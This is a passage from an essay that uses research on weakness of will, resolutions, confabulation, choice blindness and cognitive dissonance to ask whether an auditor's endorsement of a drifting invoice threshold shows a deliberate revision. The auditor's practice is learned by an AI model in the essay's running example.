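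Holton concludes from this work that when the two rewards are close in value, thinking about the benefits of waiting tends to make people give in sooner, because those benefits now look smaller. When waiting brings a much larger reward, thinking about the benefits seems to strengthen their resolve.

Holton explains the shift partly through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016), he thinks people under temptation foresee that they will probably give in. Because they want to think well of themselves, they are uncomfortable believing both that they should resist and that they won't. The easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to stop believing that they should resist. This can happen before they act, unlike the better-known change of attitude that follows an act.

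The experiments only partly support Holton's claim. In a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, May (2009) points out that the children came to value the preferred reward less but did not come to prefer the other one. Holton says that the full reversal has typically happened by the time a person gives in, but May replies that the findings don't show this. The experiments also involved sweets and ten-minute waits, which are very different from audit thresholds and fourteen months.

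Still, the finding about close values suggests that an auditor would be vulnerable when deciding about a single invoice. Her policy of tracing everything above 5,000 euros may matter far more to her than an evening at home, but she never has to choose between the two. She chooses between tracing one 8,000-euro invoice, which is probably genuine, and leaving half an hour earlier, and she values these almost equally. Holton describes the same problem for a smoker who wants to quit. No single cigarette will do much harm, so each time the smoker can prefer to smoke this one and give up soon after.

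A shifted judgement can also guide conduct for much longer than a moment of weakness lasts. The philosopher Neil Levy applies Holton's term to people who relapse into drug use after hours or days spent finding the money and then the drug. He thinks the best explanation for this sustained effort is that they have come to judge, all things considered, that they should take the drug. (Holton himself thinks addicts often act against their judgement.) Similarly, if the auditor approves on Monday a sampling plan that stops at 20,000 and works through it until Friday, impulse is a poor explanation of what she did.

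An auditor whose judgement has shifted will sincerely answer yes to the endorsement question, because she now thinks small invoices are hardly worth anyone's time. If the shift lasts only as long as the pressure, she may say no the next morning. But if she has reached the same conclusion on forty deadline evenings, it may have become her settled opinion, and asking on a quiet morning won't help. The assistant will then raise the threshold in its learned model because of a judgement that the deadlines produced.

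### When it is reasonable to change a resolution

To tell this auditor apart from the one who reviewed her error data, the assistant could ask about more than approval, drawing on Holton's account of when people may reasonably go back on a resolution.

He distinguishes revising a resolution (changing it) from reconsidering it (suspending it while one decides afresh). In his view, a resolution gives a person a strong reason not to reconsider it when the prompt comes from the desires it was meant to defeat. Once she does reconsider, having made the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may reasonably decide to drop it. So the auditor who asks herself at nine in the evening whether this invoice is worth half an hour may err by asking the question at all, even if she reasons well from there.

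The first question is whether the auditor had new information. Ginet, also reviewing *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, reports that Holton defends a general habit of not reconsidering a resolution unless something relevant has come to light. Three years of error data would qualify, but the auditor at nine in the evening knew nothing about small invoices that she hadn't known in January. Holton allows that someone who becomes convinced that a resolution rested on a false premise can drop it without weakness of will, even if the conviction is unreasonable. So an auditor who changes her practice because she misread her error data makes a mistake, but she isn't being weak-willed. Holton adds that the conviction must not be a rationalization set off by the desires the resolution was supposed to defeat. An auditor who opens the error file at nine in the evening, looking for a reason to stop, may fail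 this condition even if the figures she finds are real.

The log can help us judge whether she made the change under the pull of the deadline, because we can check whether the first plan at 20,000 dates from filing week or from a quiet week in July. But pressure doesn't always make a revision unreasonable. If a client buys a competitor and its invoices triple, tracing everything above 5,000 might take so many nights that the larger contracts go unread. An auditor who kept to her January resolution would then be unreasonable, like the man who refuses water.

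The assistant could also ask why the auditor chose the old threshold. If she adopted 5,000 because she knew that tired people talk themselves out of checking small invoices, then deciding while tired that small invoices don't matter is what she was guarding against. The same thought deserves more consideration if she chose 5,000 because it was a round number.

Ginet offers a way to make this more exact, using a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. Someone will pay you a fortune on Tuesday if, on Monday, you intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do you no other harm. By Wednesday you have the money and no reason to drink. You have learned nothing you didn't expect, yet changing your mind seems sensible. Ginet's explanation is that on Monday you already regarded this change of mind as correct, whereas someone who makes an ordinary resolution regards the change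 of mind she fears as a mistake. So the assistant could ask the auditor whether, in January, she would have called her present reason for skipping small invoices a good reason or an excuse.

Her answers would be more informative than a plain yes, but they would not settle whether the change was deliberate. They depend on her memory of when and why she changed, and a person whose judgement has shifted may describe an excuse as new information. Holton also meant his criteria to show whether a revision is reasonable, and an unreasonable revision can still be deliberate.

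### Is a shifted judgement deliberate?

The auditor whose judgement shifted arguably did revise her threshold deliberately. She knew she was stopping at 20,000, and she did so because she thought small invoices rarely matter. May makes a related objection to Holton, who concludes from judgement shift that judgement is not in control when people give in to temptation. May replies that if their judgement really has changed, they are acting on it, so in one sense it is in control. Holton may mean only that *good* judgement is not in control, but May thinks that would hardly be surprising.

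The case against calling the change deliberate is that the deadline made small invoices seem unimportant, and a deadline is no evidence about which invoices are false. To apply the test for deliberate revision, we keep the deadline and change the evidence. Suppose a colleague had mentioned that evening that two invoices of about 9,000 euros had just turned out to be false at a similar client. If the auditor would have found another reason to go home, her original reason did not cause the change, and the change was erosion.

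But she might have sighed and gone back to 5,000. Karniol and Miller found a drop in value only where the options were close, so a person under temptation may still respond to strong evidence while giving too little weight to ordinary evidence. In that case, both her reason and the deadline contributed to the change. I would still class it as erosion if the thought would never have persuaded her without the deadline. If it might have persuaded her anyway, there may be no clear answer. Schwenkler, in *How Temptation Works*, accepts that there isn't always a clear line between reasonably changing one's mind and giving in, partly because people who give in often believe they are being reasonable.

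Asking auditors whether they endorse the change is a weak test here, because an auditor who responded to error data and one who responded to a deadline can both sincerely say that they thought about it and decided small invoices weren't worth the time.

### Whether a resolution can protect itself

If resolutions reliably prevented judgement shift, the assistant would have less to worry about with an expert who had made one. Holton's book treats a resolution as a pair of intentions. The auditor intends to trace every invoice above 5,000, and she also intends not to let anything deflect her from that first intention. Her judgement has no opportunity to shift as long as she refuses to reopen the question.

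Liberman argues that the second intention is as exposed as the first. Her argument relies on a principle about means and ends. If someone seems to have a reason to pursue an end, and there is only one rational way to achieve it, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. Applied to the auditor, the steps are:

1. Temptation makes it seem that she has a reason to skip the invoice.
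2. She can't make sense of skipping it unless she intends to, so she seems to have a reason to form that intention.
3. It would be inconsistent to intend both to skip it and to trace it, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention to trace it.
4. To give up that intention rationally she must reconsider it.
5. She can't rationally reconsider it while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to drop the second intention too.

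The apparent reason is as strong at the last step as at the first. A third intention to protect the second would not help, because the same argument would apply to the third.

Holton thinks people resist temptation through willpower, which he regards as a skill or faculty that takes effort and tires with use. Liberman replies that willpower would have to be stronger at the second level than at the first, and she sees no reason why it should be. Holton's evidence for the faculty has also weakened. He relied on experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on puzzles. When Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) repeated a related experiment in 23 laboratories, they found an effect close to zero.

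I think Holton has a better reply in his earlier paper, where he says that not reconsidering has to be unreflective, the product of ingrained habits. Liberman's argument concerns a person trying to make sense of what she is about to do. An auditor who has trained herself to pick up the next invoice without asking whether doing so is worthwhile never starts that reasoning. But then the habit, rather than the second intention, protects her from temptation, which is close to conceding Liberman's point. Liberman claims only that the second intention can't be relied on to explain how people resist temptation.

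Liberman proposes that a resolution consists of an intention and a desire not to reconsider it. The desire is a second-order attitude, like Frankfurt's volitions, but it concerns an intention. People can rationally act against a desire, as when they file taxes they would rather not file, so an auditor's apparent reason to reconsider her intention is not also a reason to drop the desire. The desire can therefore survive a change in her judgement about the invoices. If Liberman is right, the auditor might say that 20,000 is fine and also that she wishes she hadn't reopened the question in filing week. We would not learn about that wish if she only answered yes to the endorsement question.

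### What people call weak-willed

Holton originally claimed that his account captured what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. The philosopher Alfred Mele tested this with a story about a smoker who judges it best to quit but never decides to. Although the smoker had broken no resolution, 80% of participants agreed that he displayed some weakness of will. When Mele asked other participants whether the smoker displayed *no* weakness of will, only 58% disagreed.

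In the first experiment in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010), 97 people each read one of four stories, in which a character acted against their own judgement, a resolution, both or neither. They then rated their agreement that the character displayed weakness of will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The stories differed in subject, from a broken diet to an affair, so for the second experiment May and Holton wrote four versions of a single story about skydiving and gave them to 274 students.

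| The character acted against | Average rating, varied stories | Average rating, skydiving stories |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Both factors raised the ratings, but neither alone made people clearly agree. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary concept has no strict definition and that people apply it more readily the more typical features a case has. Holton withdrew his claim about ordinary usage.

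The researchers suspected that the skydiving ratings were lower because nobody in the story did anything bad. In a third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who had resolved to stay in and read but went out with friends. Students gave higher ratings when the friends were going to pick fights with immigrant children than when they were going for pizza and a film. The effect was modest (p = 0.045).

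These results suggest caution in interpreting the words experts use, but they don't undermine the distinction between acting against a judgement and revising a resolution, which holds whatever people call the two. An auditor who says "I got lazy" has not told the assistant whether she still thought 5,000 was right when she skipped the invoices. She may also be more likely to say it if she now thinks skipping them was wrong.

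### Breaking a standard without giving it up

So far the auditor has either acted against her judgement or changed it. Schwenkler argues that philosophers have overlooked another form of temptation, in which a person breaks a decision without revoking or even questioning it. In his example, he is in his office one morning and has decided to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He fetches coffee, answers a few emails, looks into the literature and reformats his bibliography. Each is "only" a short break or "just" something that needs doing anyway. At noon the paper is a few paragraphs longer at most, although he never decided not to write.

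This is possible because a decision often leaves open what would count as keeping it. Schwenkler thinks it can happen even with a decision to avoid something. For example, a man who has given up drinking on weekday evenings might tell himself that a small glass of wine isn't really drinking. Such a person usually doesn't think he is doing anything wrong, so he isn't akratic in the usual sense. Holton's advice not to reconsider would not help him, because he isn't reconsidering his decision.

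An auditor could treat her threshold in the same way. She traces everything above 5,000, but makes exceptions for a supplier she has known for years, a small client, or an unusually busy week. If the assistant asks whether she endorses the move to 20,000, she may answer that there has been no move. Neither branch of the procedure fits this reply. She could see from the log how many exceptions she has made, yet sincerely defend each one and still think of 5,000 as her rule. The assistant would either learn the exceptions as a rule from her conduct, or rely on her answer and keep drafting a plan she hardly ever follows.

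### When there was only a habit

Many experts have never made a resolution about most of what they do. The auditor may have traced invoices from 5,000 up because her first firm did, and kept doing it without thinking. Holton gives the example of someone who forces herself out of bed at six every morning to run, until she does it automatically and no longer needs willpower. Unlike this auditor, the runner began with a resolution.

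If deadlines then push her to 20,000, she isn't weak-willed on Holton's account, because she has no resolution to revise. She may not be akratic either, since she may never have judged that 5,000 was best. One habit has replaced another. She didn't adopt the old threshold to resist a temptation, so it would be pointless to ask which one.

But her first firm may have done so. A firm that has seen tired auditors cut corners might set a low threshold so that nobody has to decide at nine in the evening whether an invoice matters. Its employees can follow the rule for years without knowing why it exists. In that case the old threshold did protect against deadline pressure, but the auditor can't tell the assistant that. A partner or the firm's manual would be a better source.

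The learned model can't show whether 5,000 was a resolution or a habit, because the assistant built it from conduct that would look the same either way. If it was only a habit, the endorsement question may be the first time the auditor has considered any threshold. If so, she is choosing a standard for the first time whether she endorses 20,000 or keeps to 5,000, and endorsing 20,000 doesn't mean giving up one she chose earlier.

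## Whether people know why they act as they do

An auditor who has never thought about her threshold will probably still give a reason if the assistant asks why it rose. She might say that invoices below 20,000 euros rarely contain errors that matter. The case for the endorsement question depends on such answers correctly explaining how a change came about, but people can honestly give a wrong reason.

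Suppose deadlines raised her threshold. She is lying if she knows this and talks about errors to mislead the assistant. She is deceiving herself if she can see the evidence in a log full of late nights but avoids the obvious conclusion because she doesn't want to be an auditor who cuts corners. In that case she believes, or nearly believes, what she says.

*Rationalization* means giving a justifying reason that did not produce the act, whatever the speaker knows. The auditor's talk of errors is therefore a rationalization whether she is lying, deceiving herself or mistaken. *Confabulation* means giving a reason that was not one's real reason while believing that it was. A confabulated reason doesn't have to flatter the speaker or justify the act. The auditor might sincerely confess that she got lazy, when in fact the assistant's drafts had been creeping upwards and she had signed them.

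*Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, distinguishes between motives that keep people from knowing themselves and limits that would exist without any motive. An auditor who fears a reprimand may tell the truth once she is sure she won't get one. But if she has no access to the real cause of her action, she can't report it, however much she wants to help.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

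In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case that people lack access to the causes of their behavior. They reviewed evidence that people can be unaware of something that influenced them, unaware of their response to it, or unaware that it affected their response.

In one experiment, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by at a shop to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid in a row, was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

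Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own conduct by relying on a theory, often a widely shared one, about why people do such things, rather than by looking inward. They pick the most plausible cause, which is often the real one, so their explanations can be correct. They get it wrong when the real cause is something nobody would think of, such as an item's position in a row. Auditors would find error data a very plausible cause of a higher threshold, so on this view an auditor might mention it whether or not she had ever looked at any.

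To test the idea, they proposed comparing "actors", who do something and then say why, with "observers", who only hear the situation described and guess how people would react. If actors are no more accurate than observers, the actors seem to have no private source of information. In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Bellows, participants read about a woman applying for a counselling job. The researchers varied details between participants, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated her on several qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. On most ratings, their answers closely matched the observers' guesses but poorly matched the details' actual effects. The exception was her intelligence, where participants were largely right about what had influenced them.

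This comparison has serious faults. If the auditor drops a client because he keeps shouting at her, any stranger could guess the reason, but she may know it in some other way. In 1987 the psychologist P. A. White judged the original proposal untestable as it stood, because nobody could say how much introspection goes into a report or assume that more introspection makes a report more accurate. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount this history in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* and say that the line of research then stalled.

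There was also a statistical problem, because the "real" effect of the spilled coffee was the difference between two groups' average ratings, while each participant was describing only its effect on her. If the coffee lowered one participant's rating and raised another's, both could report its influence correctly even though the average effect was zero. Critics who reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that participants did have some access to what had influenced them.

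A difficulty with the stocking experiment is that four identical pairs give a shopper no good reason to prefer any of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. This seems plausible, since a shopper may know that she chose the pair on the right because it seemed finest to her, without knowing that its position made it seem finest. Likewise, the auditor whose judgement shifted under a deadline may be right that she skipped small invoices because they seemed unimportant, even though she doesn't know why they seemed unimportant.

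### Reasons for the wrong face

Johansson and colleagues wanted an experiment in which they could be sure that a stated reason was not the real one. In the first version, published in 2005, participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

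Participants objected at the time to 13% of the switches. The researchers classed no more than 26% as detected, even including what people said in interviews afterwards. In most of the other cases, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

Some explanations named features that only the new face had, such as blonde hair when the participant had picked the dark-haired woman, so those reasons can't have produced the choice. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study, mentions that other participants described features missing from the picture they were holding, which suggests that they were still drawing on the original choice.

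In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which reports followed a switch scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between the reasons people gave for their actual choices and those they invented after a switch. For the 2006 paper, the team collected new reports from 80 people, who had four seconds to consider each pair. After removing the switches that participants had detected and some unusable recordings, they had 228 reports on genuine choices and 163 on switched ones. In half of the sessions, the experimenter asked for reasons and let people stop when they liked. In the others, the experimenter nodded, said "yes, yes" and asked follow-up questions to keep people talking for up to a minute. The short reports averaged 20 words and the long ones 97.

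The researchers then counted more than 30 features of the language. They expected people who were inventing a reason on the spot to hesitate, hedge, laugh nervously, use simpler words or speak less personally. The table shows some results for the long reports.

| Per 100 words of the long reports | Genuine choice | Switched choice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose" | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.44 |
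| Filled pauses such as "um" | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0.23 |
| First-person pronouns | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| Nouns | 8.9 | 7.8 | 0.02 |
| Positive adjectives | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.02 |

Only the counts of nouns and positive adjectives differed significantly. Neither difference appeared in the short reports or in those from 2005, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for running so many tests. A failure to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, as Johansson and colleagues admit. But the same kind of word count showed more than twenty differences between the reports of men and women, so the method could detect some kinds of difference.

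An assistant may therefore be unable to tell from the auditor's explanation whether she had a real reason for her threshold, because someone without one may well sound just as fluent, detailed and unhesitating. Her certainty may be no better a guide. After the 2005 experiment, the researchers asked participants who had reported no switches whether they would have noticed if someone had switched their choices, and 84% said they would.

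Moore and Haggard, in a commentary published with the 2006 paper, object that people care little which of two strangers is prettier. They suggest that in such an artificial setting, people find it easier to make up a reason than to accept that their action went wrong. They add that people generally know what they are doing when they act voluntarily, but that their reasons for acting are easier to reshape afterwards. The team answered with a study in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked their favourite and were then given the other one to sample without being told. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the choice was between cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit. Later experiments extended the method to moral and political opinions.

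The auditor differs from these participants because she really did sign the plans that stop at 20,000. Choice blindness shows that people can give convincing reasons where none existed, but not that they do so when they have a real reason to report. In its reply to Moore and Haggard, the team claims only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulation, and treats the idea that ordinary reports are full of it as still to be tested.

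### A hundred choices between homes

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people know how much weight they give to different considerations. Its five main studies included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers.

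Each chooser made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine features. In two of the studies, the options were homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and choosers had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Choosers were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

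From the choices, the researchers worked out what each person had been doing. In the fullest way of choosing, a person gives option A the value

V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₉x₉(A)

and picks the option with the higher value. Here xᵢ(A) is how A scores on feature i, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that feature. People can also take shortcuts. They can decide on a single feature, give equal weight to every feature they care about, or note which option is better on each feature while ignoring by how much. The researchers fitted models with and without these shortcuts and found that only 40% of people used the full method. Older studies had assumed that everyone did, and so may have judged people to be wrong about themselves when the error lay in the researchers' model.

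Participants then reported how much they had cared about each feature. For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation). The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People described their shortcuts less accurately. Between 35% and 47% got the whole combination right, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

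The observers each saw all of one chooser's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights. Their average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although the choosers weren't paid for accuracy. This repeats Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with a separate model of each person instead of group averages, and here the choosers were more accurate than the observers. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation, but they can't exclude the possibility that choosers were drawing on memories of earlier choices, or on private theories about themselves that no observer could know.

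Decision scientists did not expect this. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 of them, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value. Senior faculty predicted the lowest correlation, 0.32.

But the averages hide large differences between people, whose accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers found nothing that reliably predicted who was accurate, including scores on a questionnaire about one's own insight and experience with the kind of choice in question. Having rented several homes is much less experience than twenty years of auditing, so the result may not carry over to professionals. Still, it gives an assistant no reason to trust an expert's account on the grounds that she is senior or considers herself self-aware.

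### Noticing a switch and saying nothing

Two other studies from 2025 suggest that people in choice-blindness experiments know more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that earlier experiments counted a switch as undetected if the participant didn't mention it, although a person can notice a switch without mentioning it.

Researchers asked 41 people to pick the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. On eight of the 30 trials, they then showed participants the photograph they had not picked as if it were their choice. Participants looked at the photograph for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. They mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the switches and asked them to mark the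 switched pairs on a sheet showing all 30. Participants correctly marked 83% of the switches they had not mentioned, and rarely marked an unswitched pair. Their pupils had also widened when the wrong photograph appeared, whether or not they mentioned the switch.

Ten participants never mentioned a switch. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing whatever was on the screen. They knew the reasons weren't their own, so they weren't confabulating, and if they thought they were playing along with the task, they weren't quite lying either. Similarly, an auditor who takes the endorsement question for a form that requires a justification may supply one without claiming, even to herself, that it explains what happened.

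The evidence is weaker for the kind of picture used in the original experiment. When Grassi and colleagues showed black-and-white faces to 23 other people, participants later recognised only 29% of the switches they had not mentioned. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so participants may have noticed more switches and forgotten them. Their pupils widened even at switches that they neither mentioned nor recognised afterwards. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise, but an earlier team had attributed a similar widening to mental effort without awareness, and pupil size alone can't show which explanation is right.

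Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of unreported detection conclusive, which seems fair for the colour photographs. It is harder to say how much of the 2005 result unreported detection explains, because those participants held a real card and could not attribute a mistake to a computer. Johansson's group also reported, after testing nearly 500 people, that many were utterly surprised to learn of the switches.

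Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, varied how much participants could trust the experimenter. They had 77 students choose between faces on a computer and justify each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose". On trials 7, 10 and 14, the computer switched the chosen face for the other one, which students could report by clicking "I chose the other card". Between trials 8 and 9, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing the researcher either fixed it confidently or made it clear that he didn't know how.

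| Share of students who detected the switch | Trial 7, before the error | Trial 10 | Trial 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The groups differed significantly only on trial 10, so the effect was short-lived, and each group had fewer than 30 people. Two further experiments gave people cues about the researchers' competence before the task, and also found more detection when the researchers seemed unreliable. The students may have looked more carefully once they doubted the experimenter, or they may have become more willing to say what they had already seen. Either way, their silence before the error had depended partly on trust. An auditor who trusts her assistant may likewise accept its statement that she moved her threshold in March, and explain why she did, even if she didn't.

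How the researcher asks also affects how many switches people detect. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and others in which people detected 33% of switches under the ordinary procedure and 80% when an interviewer helped them go back over the moment of choice.

### When people's reports are good

The experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because participants had different tasks. Morris and colleagues asked people how much each of nine features had mattered over a hundred choices. In the face experiments, a participant had to remember which of two strangers' faces she had just picked and then explain that single choice. She could know that she likes large eyes and still forget which face she pointed to. If both faces had large eyes, she could even describe her taste accurately while explaining a choice she hadn't made.

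The experiments also differed in the kind of influence people had to report. People would accept size, traffic and kitchen quality as reasons for choosing a home, and the researchers named these in a list. Nobody would defend position in a row as a reason for choosing stockings. People may be fairly good at reporting how they weigh the considerations they recognise, but poor at spotting influences they would never give as reasons. This is an inference from comparing the two experiments, since neither tested both kinds of influence on the same people, but it fits the results of each.

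If this is right, the assistant can expect better answers to some questions than to others. The auditor can probably say how much she cares about the amount on an invoice, the supplier's record and the client's controls. She is less likely to know whether the time of day affected her, or whether she would have chosen 20,000 if the assistant's draft hadn't already stopped there, and these are the influences that would make the change erosion.

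The tasks were also easier than hers in ways that would help introspection. Morris and colleagues laid out the features in a table, whereas an invoice comes with no such list. They acknowledge that people may be less aware of features that nobody has listed for them.

It isn't clear whether higher stakes would make people more accurate. Grassi and colleagues cite research in which children noticed about 85% of switches between familiar chocolate brands, and in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own rule-breaking. But self-relevance made no difference in the study of children and adolescents that tested it directly, and a chance to win money didn't help the participants judging photographs. Morris and colleagues also warn that when a choice might reveal a bias, people may prefer not to know about it, or may know and not want to say. An auditor whose reputation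 depends on her thoroughness has stronger motives for either than someone choosing a film, because she has far more to protect.

### Explaining a change over fourteen months

The auditor may know exactly how little weight she now gives to small invoices without knowing why that changed. To explain the change, she would have to remember how she used to judge them, recognise that she judges them differently now, and identify what made the difference. The participants in the study of homes did not have to do any of this. They described a single session that had just ended, and the models fitted to their choices kept each person's weights constant throughout.

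Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment for future work that would come closer. Researchers could alter how people choose in a way the participants would not predict, such as with a subtle visual cue, and then ask them how their way of choosing had changed. This would show whether people can describe a change in themselves over an hour or so, but not whether they can say what caused it, or whether they can do either over a year.

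An experiment by Conway and Ross (1984) gives some reason to doubt people's memories of how they used to be. Students rated their own study skills, then either took a course to improve them or joined a waiting list. Afterwards the researchers asked both groups to recall their original ratings. Those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no such tendency. The course didn't raise anyone's grades. Apparently the students who took it assumed it had helped and adjusted their memory of their original ratings to match.

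The auditor may have a similar theory about herself, namely that experience teaches an auditor where the risks are. This theory is reasonable and often true, but if she applies it to her own fourteen months, she may remember her old threshold as a beginner's caution and the new one as something she learned, even if nothing she saw in that time was relevant to small invoices. Her memory would then seem to confirm a deliberate revision that her theory had already assumed. She can check the old figure in the log, but the log doesn't record what she thought of it.

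### Whether an invented reason can be useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalization in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). He uses the term for cases where a person acts, then works out what beliefs and desires would have made the act reasonable, and often adopts them. He thinks the resulting story is useful, though he agrees that it is a fiction because reasoning didn't produce the act.

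Cushman starts from the fact that habits, instincts and social norms also guide what people do, and that these can carry information the person has never put into words. Suppose that over twenty years the auditor has come to skip invoices from certain suppliers by feel. When a junior asks why, she says that those suppliers' delivery notes always match, which she had never thought before. Years of finding errors in some files and none in others may have shaped her habit, in which case the belief she has just made up could well be true. Now that she has stated it, she can test it, teach it to the junior and use it to plan work for a new client. Cushman sees this as a transfer of information from a system that can only act to one that can reason.

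If he is right, an assistant would be foolish to discard every reason given after the act. An expert's skill often consists of habits learned through practice. The auditor's explanation may be worthless as an account of why she acted, but it may still be the best available description of her habits.

Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel reply that Cushman's definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by rationalization, and that his account obscures the harm rationalization can do. Someone who wants a convenient conclusion and looks until she finds arguments for it is not extracting hidden knowledge from her conduct.

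How useful the reasons are also depends on what shaped the habit. If suppliers' errors shaped it, the auditor can learn something about suppliers from a belief she draws from it. If late evenings shaped it, the habit reflects when she gets tired, but she would still come to believe that small invoices are harmless, because that belief would make skipping them reasonable.

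## Dissonance reduction and approval that follows the act

The auditor may approve of her new threshold without inventing a reason for it. Many psychologists have held that acting against an attitude can be enough to change it. If they are right, her lapse could cause the approval that the assistant later takes as a sign that she revised the threshold deliberately.

Leon Festinger set out the theory behind this idea in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). The auditor is uncomfortable because she believes she should trace every invoice above 5,000 euros but knows she stopped at 20,000 last night. To feel better, she could go back to 5,000 tonight, blame the deadline, tell herself the matter is trivial, or decide that 20,000 is a sensible threshold after all. The last response is *dissonance reduction*, which means changing an attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against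 it. It comes after the act, whereas Holton's judgement shift comes before.

Later researchers asked when the change should be largest. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter, reports that Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and Joel Cooper made free choice a necessary condition. If a partner had ordered the auditor to stop at 20,000, she could attribute the lapse to the order and keep her opinion. Elliot Aronson argued that dissonance is strongest when people's conduct clashes with their view of themselves as competent and decent. So the auditor's approval should grow after a lapse, especially if she felt free to stay and takes pride in being thorough. This complicates the endorsement question, because the experts who care most about their standards would also have the strongest motive to approve of dropping them.

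### A dollar for a lie

In the best-known test of the theory, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Later, an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers excluded 11 students, which left 20 in each group. The average rating was 1.35 among those who had lied for $1, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20, and −0.45 in the control group.

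Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was an obvious excuse for lying. A student who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, but he could feel better by deciding that the tasks had been quite fun. For the auditor, a crushing deadline is like the $20, because it explains why she stopped whether or not she thinks she was right to. The theory predicts that she will approve more of stopping after evenings when she could easily have stayed.

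In 1967, Daryl Bem explained the same result without assuming that people feel discomfort. According to his *self-perception* theory, people often work out their attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, as an onlooker would. Someone who praises a task for $20 may just want the money, but someone who praises it for $1 probably liked it. Bem described the experiment to other people and asked them to estimate a participant's attitude, and their estimates followed the same pattern. On this view, the auditor sees a year of plans that stop at 20,000 and concludes that she must think 20,000 is enough.

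The theories differ on whether the change depends on discomfort. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) gave students an inert pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Students who expected the pill to make them tense hardly changed their attitudes, apparently because they blamed it for their unease. Bem's theory doesn't predict this, because an onlooker would draw the same conclusion from the essay whatever the pill was supposed to do.

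In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that self-perception explains what happens when people depart slightly from their stated position but stay within the range they find acceptable, and that dissonance explains what happens when they go beyond it. If so, the two theories apply to different auditors. One who thinks 5,000 is right and stops at 20,000 has reason to feel uncomfortable. In the slow slide, each skipped invoice seemed acceptable, so the auditor would have felt little discomfort, but her opinion could still have shifted to match her habits.

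### Thirty-nine laboratories

In *induced compliance* experiments, psychologists lead people to act against an attitude they hold. The largest is Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, for which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The team based its design on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect, a difference of 2.40 standard deviations between group averages (d = 2.40).

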